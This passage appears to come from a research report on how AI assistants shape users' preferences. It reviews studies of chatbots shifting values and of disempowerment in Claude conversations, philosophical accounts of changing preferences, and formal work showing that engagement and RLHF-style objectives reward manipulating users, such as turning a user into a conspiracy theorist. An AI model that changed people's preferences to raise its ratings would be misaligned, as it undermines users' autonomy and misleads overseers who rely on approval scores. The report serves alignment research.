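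An AI system can also influence people when it hasn't been told to persuade them. Rahman and colleagues asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers facing real dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city, which would mean leaving a place that the stranger and his partner both liked. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and filled in a values questionnaire after each. For the second dilemma only, 150 of them first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told to help people think and never to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

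The questionnaire measured four groups of values: openness to change (*O*), self-enhancement (*E*), which covers things like achievement and power, conservation (*C*), which covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence (*T*), or concern for others. After subtracting each person's average rating, to allow for people who rate everything highly, the researchers calculated how much weight a person gave to personal over social values:

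$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{4O + 3E}{7} - \frac{5C + 5T}{10}$$

The numbers 4, 3, 5 and 5 are the number of questions about each group. A score of zero means equal weight on both sides. Everyone started slightly on the social side, and a conversation with any of the three models moved people towards the personal side. Compared with people who only read the summary, the shift was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini on a questionnaire with a six-point scale. These are small to medium effects, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. Self-enhancement accounted for most of the shift.

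The shift had largely disappeared by the next questionnaire, which followed a third dilemma that took people about six minutes. The remaining differences from the comparison group ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. So the conversations seem to have changed which values were on people's minds, but probably not what they valued in general. Even a brief shift could matter to someone who makes a lasting decision during it. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra thinking time may explain part of the shift.

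How much people liked or trusted the model did not detectably predict how much their values changed. Rahman and colleagues also describe a study by Teng and colleagues in which a bot instructed to change people's moral judgements did so in five-minute chats, and the effect lasted two weeks. Participants rated that bot about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one. In both studies, people's impressions of the AI were a poor guide to how much it had influenced them.

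Hidden influence does not always accumulate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that, for eight weeks, argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that experiments that place people in such conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force users to have them.

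This result is a reason for caution about the more alarming experiments, but it only partly applies to assistants like Ana's. The participants already had a view on the policy, and the topic may seldom have come up in ordinary use. An assistant that books someone's evenings can act without the subject coming up, and it may act when the person has no view at all.

### What users of Claude do and how they rate it

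Experiments can't show how often people hand over important judgements in daily life. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Under their definition, people are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Values here are deep principles that guide a person across many situations, so a change in someone's taste in hobbies would not usually count. Deference doesn't count by itself either, since people can defer to a doctor or a parent without losing anything.

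The researchers could rarely tell a person's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as when a user repeatedly asked Claude to decide who was right in a quarrel with a partner. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rate this potential in each relevant conversation from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, occurring in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, but still above one in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

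Signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018 per cent, they had taken actions that did not fit their values. Some of them sent a message Claude had drafted to a romantic interest or relative, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The study found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgement in this sample, but it could detect one only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, so it would have missed people who noticed later or never noticed.

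Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate set of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users had acted or made value judgements against their own values. These low ratings partly reflect the method, because the researchers used regret as one sign of such cases.

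The ratings come from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Users with distorted beliefs may also have liked the conversation for other reasons. But the pattern fits the idea that people object to influence mainly when they notice it. This pattern creates a problem for developers who train assistants on such ratings.

### Judging an agent that speaks for you

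People might judge an agent better if they had helped to build it. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK to create agents that would state their preferences about household energy, a subject on which few people have settled views. Each person corrected a written description of themselves, compared the agent's answers to test questions with their own, and refined the description where the answers differed. Ten of the 12 later strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

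Fell then put new questions to the people and their agents separately, and the match between their answers was mixed. People sometimes chose neither side, but the agents never did. The agents also gave stronger opinions and resembled each other more than the people did. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on slowing electric car charging when little renewable power was available, the agent was in favour and the person against, a pattern nobody could have spotted from a single agent's answers.

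Some participants moved towards their agent's view during the interviews. One thought that cheaper energy for struggling households should depend on when they used it, partly because this would discourage people from watching television all day. The agent pointed out that such households might find it hard to change their habits. The participant came to agree, and said that the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". An agent and its owner can therefore agree because the agent has learned the owner's view, because the owner has adopted the agent's, or both. Owners who feel well represented may not know which happened.

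Twelve people are too few to estimate how common this is. Fell also notes that people's answers to unfamiliar questions may vary from week to week, so the later answers are not a fixed standard for judging the agents. Some of the mismatch could be because people had no stable preference to represent.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had a firmer standard because it could compare prices. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees without consulting them during the negotiations. In two of the four markets, some people got a weaker model without knowing it. The median price was $12, and for the same item the stronger model earned sellers $2.68 more and saved buyers $2.45. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is the middle. Of 28 people who had the stronger model in one of these two markets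 and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. The experiment did not measure influence on preferences, but it shows that people can be content with an agent that gets them worse deals.

### What felt ownership is evidence of

People's feeling that a decision was their own is poor evidence that nothing influenced it. Most of the analysts' choices depended on a coin flip, and those who always followed the agent were no less confident than the rest. If Ana says that pottery was her own idea, her assistant's maker shouldn't take this as proof that the assistant had little influence on it.

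The analysts may still have been right to call the recommendation their own. On a theory like Frankfurt's, someone who stands behind a decision without reservation may be its author even if an agent led her to it. Her sense of ownership is some evidence of authorship, because it suggests that she endorses what she did. Christman's theory concerns desires, but it suggests a different test for decisions, which is whether the analysts would mind learning about the coin. Some might not mind, since both methods were defensible and an analyst trained in another department might have picked the other one anyway. Others might want to redo the work. We can't infer how an analyst would react from what she felt before she knew about the coin.

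People can also feel that a decision wasn't theirs when it was. The users who said "it wasn't me" had read Claude's draft and decided to send it. Their regret suggests that the message didn't sound like them, and perhaps that they had relied on Claude too much, but it doesn't show that somebody else made the decision. People also disown choices because they turned out badly.

Much of this evidence concerns beliefs and judgements rather than preferences. The analysts judged which method to use, Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions about social media, and Kalla measured views on economic policy. Rahman and colleagues studied general values, which guide preferences but don't determine them. Sabour and colleagues come closest to measuring preferences in this report's sense, since their participants rated options for a decision. But the study gave each decision a best answer, which made it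 possible to say that the advisers had misled people.

In version C, neither class is better for Ana in advance, so there is no such answer. This might make her easier to influence than the analysts, because she has no professional standards to help her resist a suggestion. But she will spend a term finding out what pottery is like, while the analysts had about an hour and never saw how their recommendation turned out. To test her case, researchers would have to let an assistant assign people to one of two hobbies at random, wait a few months, and then ask them how much they liked the hobby and whose idea it had been.

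## Which preferences count when a person changes

A term of pottery changes Ana's preferences, so even an assistant that knew exactly how it had influenced her would have to decide which of them to serve. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) count this among the weaknesses of preference-satisfaction alignment, because it is unclear what being aligned with a person means once their preferences change. Philosophers have long discussed a version of this problem in which people choose for themselves. A helper could defer to the person's earlier, present or later preferences, or to the ones they would have after ideal reflection.

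### What someone used to want

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit recalls that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet. He later lost the desire, and he asks whether it still gives him a reason to write poems. He says the desire was not conditional on its own persistence, because he wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. A craving for curry usually is conditional in this way, since people don't want a curry that arrives after the craving has gone. An ambition or ideal often isn't, so it is less clear that losing it removes the reason it gave.

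According to Luper's *Past Desires and the Dead*, Parfit himself thought we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. Richard Brandt agreed, and thought it would be strange for people to base a decision partly on what they wanted ten years ago.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks this goes too far. He imagines Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician and gave up time with friends to practise and study, but who recently came to care most about particle physics. Friends invite her to join a band on the day a university offers her a place to study physics. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose late grandmother worked long hours in manual jobs and gave up her own hobbies so that the family could have an education. If Roshni were almost evenly split about going to university, few people would think it unreasonable to let her grandmother's wishes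 tip the decision. Pettigrew argues that Blandine may likewise give some weight to the wishes of her earlier self, whose sacrifices got her where she is.

The obvious objection to the comparison is that Blandine changed her mind, whereas Roshni's grandmother never gave up her wish. Pettigrew answers that we should think of a person as a group of selves who exist at different times, each of whom kept its values for as long as it existed. Readers who don't accept that picture can reject the comparison. Even if the comparison holds, it shows only that Blandine may honour her old ambition. An assistant that found the ambition in her old emails could remind her of it, but acting on it would require a further argument. Ana never had a view about her evenings, so she has no earlier preference to honour.

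### Being glad afterwards

The later self has a stronger claim in one respect, because she has to live with the result. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Erik, can pay £50 now for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park that he would take at ninety. The fact that he would love the trip today is a poor reason to buy it.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein based a test for nudges on this idea. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that makes people more likely to pick one option without removing the others. It passes the test if the people nudged would later judge that it left them better off, provided they were fully informed and thinking clearly. Developers apply a rougher version of this test when they train an assistant on users' ratings of what it did.

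L. A. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that the test can go wrong when a nudge changes what people value. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) illustrates this with someone who prefers to remain child-free but is nudged by the government into adopting. The new parent bonds strongly with the child and is sincerely glad. The nudge passes the test, but only because it produced the values by which the parent now judges it.

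Ana's version C shows the problem more starkly. To sharpen the contrast between the classes, suppose that she would give these ratings out of 10:

| | Her rating of pottery | Her rating of the choir |
|---|---|---|
| After a term of pottery | 8 | 3 |
| After a term in the choir | 3 | 8 |

She would approve of either class, so her approval cannot justify the assistant's choosing one over the other. The assistant's maker can still use her approval to rule out classes she would have hated.

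The maker would learn more from Ana's approval in version A. She already wanted to do pottery in that version, so she might well still have rated it above the choir after a term of singing. But the maker cannot use her actual rating to tell the two versions apart, because they differ in how she would have rated the classes if she had spent the term in the choir instead.

Approval can also favour a clearly worse option. Elizabeth Harman calls reasoning from expected approval "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, and Pettigrew adapts one of her examples. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months would remove that risk. She will love whichever child she has and not wish for a different one, so she will be glad even if she conceives now. Yet almost everyone would advise her to wait.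 Since Deborah will be glad either way, her present preference for waiting can break the tie, but Ana has no present preference between the classes.

Pettigrew shows that requiring people to approve both before and after a change also fails. Suppose someone values becoming a parent at 128 and staying child-free at 120. As a parent, this person would value parenthood at only 12 and the child-free life at 8. Parenthood comes out ahead at both times, but choosing it leads to a life the person values at 12, while staying child-free would have led to a life valued at 120, with slight regret.

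Later approval is not necessary for a good choice either. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) describes someone considering marriage who knows that they would prefer to be single if they married, and married if they stayed single. They would not approve of either choice later, but one may still be better than the other.

### Judging each life by the person who leads it

Bykvist himself judges a life by how people feel about it while they are leading it. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) applies this idea to a choice much like Ana's. A philosopher can teach at Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life they choose.

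Defining the better life as the one the philosopher will actually prefer doesn't help them choose between Oxford and Sweden, because they will prefer life in whichever place they go to. They would need to know what they were going to choose before they could work out which life was better, and by then they would have nothing left to decide.

Bykvist also argues that two natural principles about preferences and well-being contradict each other. The first is that a life is good for a person if and only if she would have a positive attitude to it while leading it. The second is that if she would prefer one life to another whichever of them she led, then the preferred life is better for her. Now suppose that she would rate two lives as follows, where positive numbers mean that she favours a life and negative numbers that she dislikes it:

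| | Her rating of life 1 | Her rating of life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| While leading life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| While leading life 2 | 8 | 6 |

The first principle implies that life 2 is good for her, because she would rate it 6 while leading it, and that life 1 is not, because she would rate it 0. The second implies that life 1 is better for her, because it has the higher rating in both rows. These conclusions conflict, because a life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is. Bykvist gives up the second principle and holds that her opinion of a life she isn't leading has no bearing on how good that life would be for her.

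For Ana, this means ignoring both 3s in the first table, since each is her rating of a class she did not take. The assistant should compare the 8 she would give pottery as a potter with the 8 she would give the choir as a singer, and these are equal. If she would rate the choir only 6 as a singer, the assistant should book pottery. This is better than asking whether she will approve, because it distinguishes a class she would love from one she would merely prefer to the alternative.

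The weakness of this approach is that it favours whichever option creates the most contented person. Suppose a third option is to spend her evenings watching a video feed, and after three months she would rate this 9. By this approach, the assistant should then give her the feed. Bykvist can reply that he assumes the preferences in his model are already rational, autonomous and authentic, and a compulsive attachment to a feed might not be. But applying that assumption requires a theory of authenticity to decide which high ratings count, and those theories conflict.

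### Giving every self some weight

Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, can change a person's preferences. L. A. Paul calls these transformative experiences. Bykvist explains that they raise the question of whether to consult the self before the change or the self after it. Paul suggests that people can instead choose by asking whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and what they would be like in it. Ana might well want to discover a new side of herself. That would be a preference she has now and a good reason to try something, but either class would satisfy it.

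Pettigrew's solution is to consult all of a person's selves. On his view, someone making a decision acts like the head of an organisation and should take account of its past, present and future members. Leaving uncertainty aside, the value of an option *a* is a weighted average:

$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(a)$$

Here *u*ᵢ(*a*) is how much the self at time *i* would value the life that follows from choosing *a*, given the values that self would have in that life. The weight *w*ᵢ is how much that self counts in the decision, and the weights add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the person uses her present beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

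Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a conservation officer or a police officer. At present she values the conservation job at 5 and the police job at 3. Conservation work would not change her values, but police training would make her value conformity more, and she would then value being a police officer at 10. Suppose that she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of *w*. The values of the two options are

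$$V(\text{police}) = 3w + 10(1-w), \qquad V(\text{conservation}) = 5w + 5(1-w) = 5$$

The police job scores 5.8 and wins when *w* is 0.6, but scores 4.4 and loses when *w* is 0.8. The switch comes at *w* = 5/7, or about 0.71.

The answer depends on how much weight a person gives her past, present and future selves, and Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few limits on those weights. He suggests giving more weight to selves who made sacrifices for the present one, or who share its memories or values. Two people with the same preferences could reasonably choose different careers because one of them identifies less with the person she would become. An assistant would therefore need to know a person's weights as well as her preferences. Pettigrew thinks an outsider could infer them from what she says and how she has chosen before, but he accepts that many people have never set them.

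The method works well for someone who wants to be a parent but would value parenthood at only 12 after becoming one. If this person gives their present self three times the weight of their future self, parenthood scores 99 and staying child-free scores 120. Pettigrew's treatment of a person who prefers to remain child-free but then bonds with an adopted child is harder to accept. In his numbers, this person values the child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38 against 12, so the nudge that first seemed illegitimate is legitimate under the method. The present self would need about 97 per cent of the weight to prevent this. An assistant that followed this rule could override almost any present objection if it could make the later self enthusiastic enough.

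The rule also assumes that different selves assign numbers on the same scale. Pettigrew compares ignoring differences in scale to averaging Celsius temperatures with Fahrenheit ones. Ana's 8 as a potter and her 8 as a singer might express different amounts of enjoyment, in which case the tie would result only from how she uses the scale.

If the 8s are comparable, weighting does not break the tie in version C. Ana has no present ratings to put into the formula. If we entered 5 for both classes to represent her lack of a view, both would score 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*). If she leaned slightly towards pottery, rating it 5 and the other class 4, pottery would win as long as her present self had any weight. A very small preference could then decide how she spends her evenings for years, and the assistant might have produced that preference by how it described the two classes.

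Pettigrew considers a case close to Ana's, in which a government nudges people who have no settled preference. He distinguishes people who would form a particular preference if they thought about it, as in version B, from people for whom there is no fact about what they would come to prefer, as in version C. He would allow nudges towards the preference that people in the first group would have formed. He rejects nudges for the second group because he thinks nobody with as much power over people's lives as a government should shape what they want. He doesn't think these nudges violate autonomy, since people may endorse their new ends on reflection. His objection applies more strongly to a company whose assistant plans the evenings of millions of people than to a friend who drags Ana along to pottery.

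### What someone would want after ideal reflection

Another approach is to ask what a person would want if they made no mistakes. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), held that what is good for someone is what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully informed and reasoned without error. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly proposed, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

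Idealising works well for Lonnie because he has a settled goal, feeling better, and a false belief about how to reach it. Idealising would also help Ana if she had a false belief, such as that the choir only took trained singers. But in version C, she could know every fact about both classes and still have no ranking of them.

She would then have to form a preference by reflecting, and the result could depend on which class she imagined first. If she started with quiet evenings at the wheel, she might come to value calm and find the choir noisy, but if she started with singing among forty other people, she might come to value company and find pottery lonely. Either could happen with full information and no errors of logic. Letting her ideal self try both classes would not obviously help, since the first might shape how she experienced the second.

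Bykvist's more general objection to idealised preferences is that what people would want with full information depends on their character, which may change with the life they choose. One could also tell each possible self how its preferences would change. This helps with desires that people want fulfilled only if the desires last. Someone who wants to marry only if they would still want to be married afterwards will lose interest on learning that they wouldn't. But people often hold ideals unconditionally. Someone who values honesty wants to be honest even in a future where they have stopped caring about it, and learning that they will stop caring need not change this.

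We could guarantee agreement by stipulating that an ideal self wants only what is objectively worth wanting. But Bykvist observes that the person's preferences then play no role, since we would have to know what was worth wanting before we could say what the ideal self wants. If pottery and the choir are equally worthwhile, even this ideal self will be indifferent between them.

Yudkowsky anticipated that reflection could lead people to want different things, and wanted the AI to act only where their extrapolated wishes agreed. That is a sensible precaution for a system acting on behalf of humanity. Under the same rule, Ana's assistant would not choose between the classes, which seems right but leaves her without a class that evening.

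Theorists of rationality also disagree about what counts as ideal, including whether it is irrational to care much less about one's distant future. Pettigrew considers someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. Whether this person would choose to pay more after ideal reflection depends partly on how that disagreement is resolved. He concludes that a nudger should nearly always use the person's own conception of rationality. An assistant that used its developer's conception could replace a person's preferences with the developer's while believing it was only correcting mistakes.

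### Binding oneself in advance

Sometimes people want a helper to follow their earlier wishes over their later ones. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the song of the Sirens, which lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. When he begs to be untied, they tie him tighter. Almost everyone thinks the crew act rightly, although they go against what he wants at that moment. He foresaw the change and knew that the desire would pass. Once the ship is out of earshot, he will be glad that they refused.

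An AI assistant can receive the same kind of order. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order her fast food. She might use exactly the same words in two different situations. If she has had a long day and will regret the meal by morning, the assistant is in the position of Ulysses' crew. If she has recovered, or has thought it over and decided she would rather enjoy her food, then refusing is lock-in.

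Carroll and colleagues then change the story so that the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. In the end she eats badly and is content. Her original order now looks more like a defence against the assistant than a restriction. Such protection is one attraction of holding assistants to people's prior preferences. In formal models, however, this policy has serious drawbacks.

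The case for binding is weaker when the person expects the change to last. Pettigrew's Fernando can irrevocably sign up to a scheme that will give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants this now, but expects that by retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Unlike Ulysses, Fernando cannot expect his later self to thank him. If he signs, he overrules a later self who will disagree with him for the rest of his life. Some people will admire this because the money does more good, but their reason is the value of charity rather than what Fernando wants.

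Ana could bind herself only to preferences she already has. She might tell the assistant to ignore commissions or to fill no more than two evenings a week, but she could not tell it to keep her loyal to pottery, because she has no view of pottery at that point.

### Telling a change of heart from a lapse

Whether to obey an earlier order often depends on whether the person has really changed. Pettigrew gives two cases. Bill has been an atheist all his life and takes pride in facing death without religion, but on his deathbed he is terrified and asks for a priest. Brenda, also a lifelong atheist, is so moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican that she converts. She is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home and also asks for a priest. Pettigrew argues that Bill's values have not changed and that fear is making him act against them, much as a craving can. Brenda's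 request expresses her new values. A helper who knew only that a lifelong atheist was asking for a priest could not tell which case it was.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, applies this difficulty to the design of AI advisers meant to help people live better by their own standards. Such an adviser would build one model of the user as they are and another of the person they aspire to be, and give advice that brings the two closer together. Lang's Anchoring Problem is whether the adviser should keep to the values the user started with ("dropping anchor") or follow whatever the user values now ("chasing the horizon").

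Suppose that the user is a lapsed vegetarian who hopes to give up meat again. A generous host offers a meat dish, and the user asks the adviser whether to eat it. The adviser points to the user's vegetarian ambitions, and the user replies that these are not their values at all. If the two have understood each other, Lang sees three possible explanations:

1. The adviser's model is bad, and the user never had this ambition or had it only in a different form.
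2. The model was accurate, but the user's values have really changed.
3. The model is still accurate, and the user denies it out of weakness of will or a lack of self-knowledge.

The adviser should correct its model if the model was wrong, update it if the user's preferences have changed, and perhaps push back if the user is making excuses. Lang suggests that the user's wording can help separate the first two cases, since "I never cared about that" points to a bad model and "I no longer care about that" to a real change. But someone making excuses could say either and sincerely believe it.

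People often drop a principle because they find it too hard to live by. A man who believes he should give away most of his spare income might find this unbearable and conclude that the principle was wrong. He may have learned something about what he values, or he may be excusing himself from a duty he still accepts. Lang treats feeling that one has betrayed oneself as evidence of weakness, and feeling distant from the old ideal as evidence of real change, but admits that neither is conclusive.

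By default, Lang sides with the values a person has endorsed after thinking them over. Lang would not make this a fixed rule, because new values often start out as feelings that the person has not yet endorsed. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that it is wrong to do so. An adviser that followed Huck's considered values would have told him to turn Jim in. An adviser that always followed his latest impulse would have done better that night, but it would also have given in to every craving the vegetarian had. Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason through the apparent change together.

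Lang's three explanations address whether a change is real, not whether the adviser should have caused it. If Ana says after a term that she is now a pottery person, the second explanation is correct and her assistant should update its model of her, but that would not justify the original booking. Lang discusses the adviser's influence separately. He worries that users may accept an adviser's description of them even when it is wrong, and that it may then come true because they believed it.

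Anchoring to Ana's starting values also works only if they favour one of the options, and before the booking the assistant could find nothing in them that favoured pottery over the choir. If it followed her latest values instead, it would be following values it had just helped to create. She might, however, have a second-order preference that bears on the choice. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about frivolity. He could do this by spending more time with a friend who already has the balance he wants. If Ana similarly wanted to become someone who enjoyed large groups, the choir would probably be the better class for her. Unlike her later ratings, that preference would have existed before she tried either class, so the assistant could use it to justify its choice.

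## How standard alignment methods can reward changing what people want

When developers pick a training method, they also pick which of a person's preferences the assistant will serve, usually without meaning to. Most methods assume one fixed reward function, so they don't distinguish between a person's earlier and later preferences. Carroll and colleagues worked out what several standard methods would reward if the assistant could change people's preferences, and found that the assistant would often score best by changing them.

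Developers still assume fixed reward functions. For example, *UPSHIFT* (2026) personalises a language model using a user's reactions to its answers. The method gives each user a single hidden measure of satisfaction, although the paper acknowledges that a user's goals may change during a conversation.

### Letting preferences move

Researchers usually describe an AI system's choices with a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′*. A reward function scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

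Carroll and colleagues add a preference state θ, which stands for whatever in a person's mind fixes how they evaluate outcomes at a given time. Their model has five parts: the possible states of the outside world, the possible preference states, the actions open to the system, a transition rule and a family of reward functions. The last two are

$$T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_\theta(s, a, s')$$

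The transition rule *T* gives the probability that action *a* leads to the new state *s′* and the new preference state θ′, so the system's actions can change what the person wants. Each preference state has its own reward function, so the model can score an event by preferences the person doesn't have at the time. For example, it can use someone's current preferences to score a future in which an assistant has manipulated her and she is happy about it.

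The preference state includes beliefs and moods because methods that learn from people's judgements can't easily separate these from preferences. A click on a misleading headline gives such a method the same data whether the person clicked out of interest, boredom or a false belief about the article.

If one policy is best according to every preference state the person could reach, it is the natural choice. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. Somebody then has to decide which preferences count before anyone can say which policy is best.

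### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

Their main example is Bob, who uses a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. He scores the two actions differently in each state:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
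| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them. Once he believes them, he wants the system always to show them, even if he later stopped believing. No policy is best by both standards, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose that Bob starts in his natural state, and that training scores each action by the preferences he has when the system takes it. The first act of influence then scores −100 and each later one +100, which gives these totals:

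| Number of steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The system scores higher by leaving Bob alone over one or two steps, but by converting him over three or more. Each step after the third adds 90 points to the advantage of converting him.

Carroll and colleagues assume that Bob's scores are what a good method of learning preferences would find if it questioned him in each state. One could object that Bob's natural self would score conversion much lower, perhaps at −10,000, if it were really so bad for him. But he would then be choosing his score to block the conversion, and his converted self could respond by raising his own scores. Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest would never settle.

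The scores don't show that influencing Bob is wrong, either. Carroll and colleagues use the same scores for Diana, who is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100, but once she has energy, she scores it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people who would object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana, although some would say the trainer should leave her alone. A formula that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases the same way.

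### What counts as an incentive to influence

To say that an assistant influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare the assistant's policy with a policy of always doing nothing. The inaction baseline is the probability of each way the person's preferences could develop if the assistant did nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities.

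An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. If even one of those policies leaves the person's preferences on their natural course, the objective creates no incentive in this sense.

The definition doesn't require the system to aim at anything. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards only random behaviour. Under the definition, this objective would create an incentive to influence if random actions happened to shift people's preferences. Some earlier definitions would treat the shift as an accidental side effect. The broader definition is more cautious, since people may not want their preferences to change by accident either.

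Ana's version C can meet the definition. Suppose that without the assistant she would have stayed at home and formed no view, and that the objective scores this outcome below the two classes, which it scores equally. The best policies are then to book pottery or to book the choir, and either one gives her a preference she would not otherwise have had. The objective therefore creates an incentive to influence her, but no incentive to make her prefer one class over the other.

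The definition also requires someone to specify what "doing nothing" means. This is fairly easy for an assistant that could leave Ana's evenings alone, but harder for a news feed, which has to show something.

### Why it doesn't help to add preferences to the state

Standard methods can be applied if Bob's preferences are treated as part of the state of the world, so that the state is the pair (*s*, θ) and a single reward function scores everything. The designer must then choose which of his preferences that function uses when they change. Bob's preferences before and after the system first shows him a conspiracy theory give different answers about whether it should have done so, but the reward function has to return one number. The mathematics doesn't require using his earlier preferences, though that may seem the obvious choice, and over three steps it leads the system to convert him.

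Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that a problem with any rule for scoring a whole history of states, preferences and actions can be rewritten as an ordinary Markov decision process with the same best policies. This may require recording the entire history in the state. A fixed reward function can therefore express any decision about whose preferences count, but someone has to make that decision first.

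### Three objectives and the preferences they use

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including some that hold the system to a person's initial preferences or to the inaction baseline. Three of the others resemble common training methods.

Some recommender systems use reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement, such as clicks. Each click comes from the user as they are at that moment, so the closest objective is *real-time reward*, the one that converts Bob:

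$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{\theta_t}(t)$$

Here *H* is the horizon, θₜ is the person's preference state at step *t*, and *R*(*t*) is short for the score of step *t*, with the subscript showing which preferences the score is based on. This objective is attractive because the person living through each moment judges it.

Real-time reward can even favour influence that the person would reject in every state. Suppose someone initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence moves them to a state in which they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20, and inaction moves them back. They prefer inaction by 5 points in both states. But over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing them twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gets more reward by keeping them in the state where they give higher scores.

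A defender of real-time reward could say that the person is happier in that state. This assumes the person uses the same scale in both states, and that assumption is also a problem for Pettigrew's weighted average. It also means overriding the person on a point they never change their mind about.

RLHF works differently, because people usually judge a response after reading all of it. If each word the model produces counts as a step, RLHF resembles *final reward*, which scores every step by the preferences the person ends up with:

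$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{\theta_{\text{end}}}(t)$$

Final reward gives people the benefit of hindsight but ignores what they wanted beforehand. It favors converting Bob even if the system acts only once, because the converted Bob scores the conversion at +100, while the unconverted Bob would have scored inaction at +10. Real-time reward at least counts his initial objection once.

The comparison with RLHF uses the idea of a changing preference loosely, since reading a few paragraphs mostly changes the rater's opinion of the response. It also assumes that raters start each response in the same frame of mind. But it helps explain why training might favour flattery, an air of authority or the omission of awkward facts, which can all improve raters' opinions as they read without making the response better.

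Who gives the ratings also matters. Paid raters often judge conversations they took no part in. Training then rewards the assistant for influencing the raters, which affects users only if the same techniques work on users. If developers train on users' own ratings, the assistant is influencing the same people who score it.

If each whole response counts as a step instead, standard RLHF looks short-sighted, because it trains the model to maximise the score of its next response and ignores the rest of the conversation. This resembles *myopic reward*, under which the system chooses each action to maximise only the expected score of the current step:

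$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_t}(t)\right]$$

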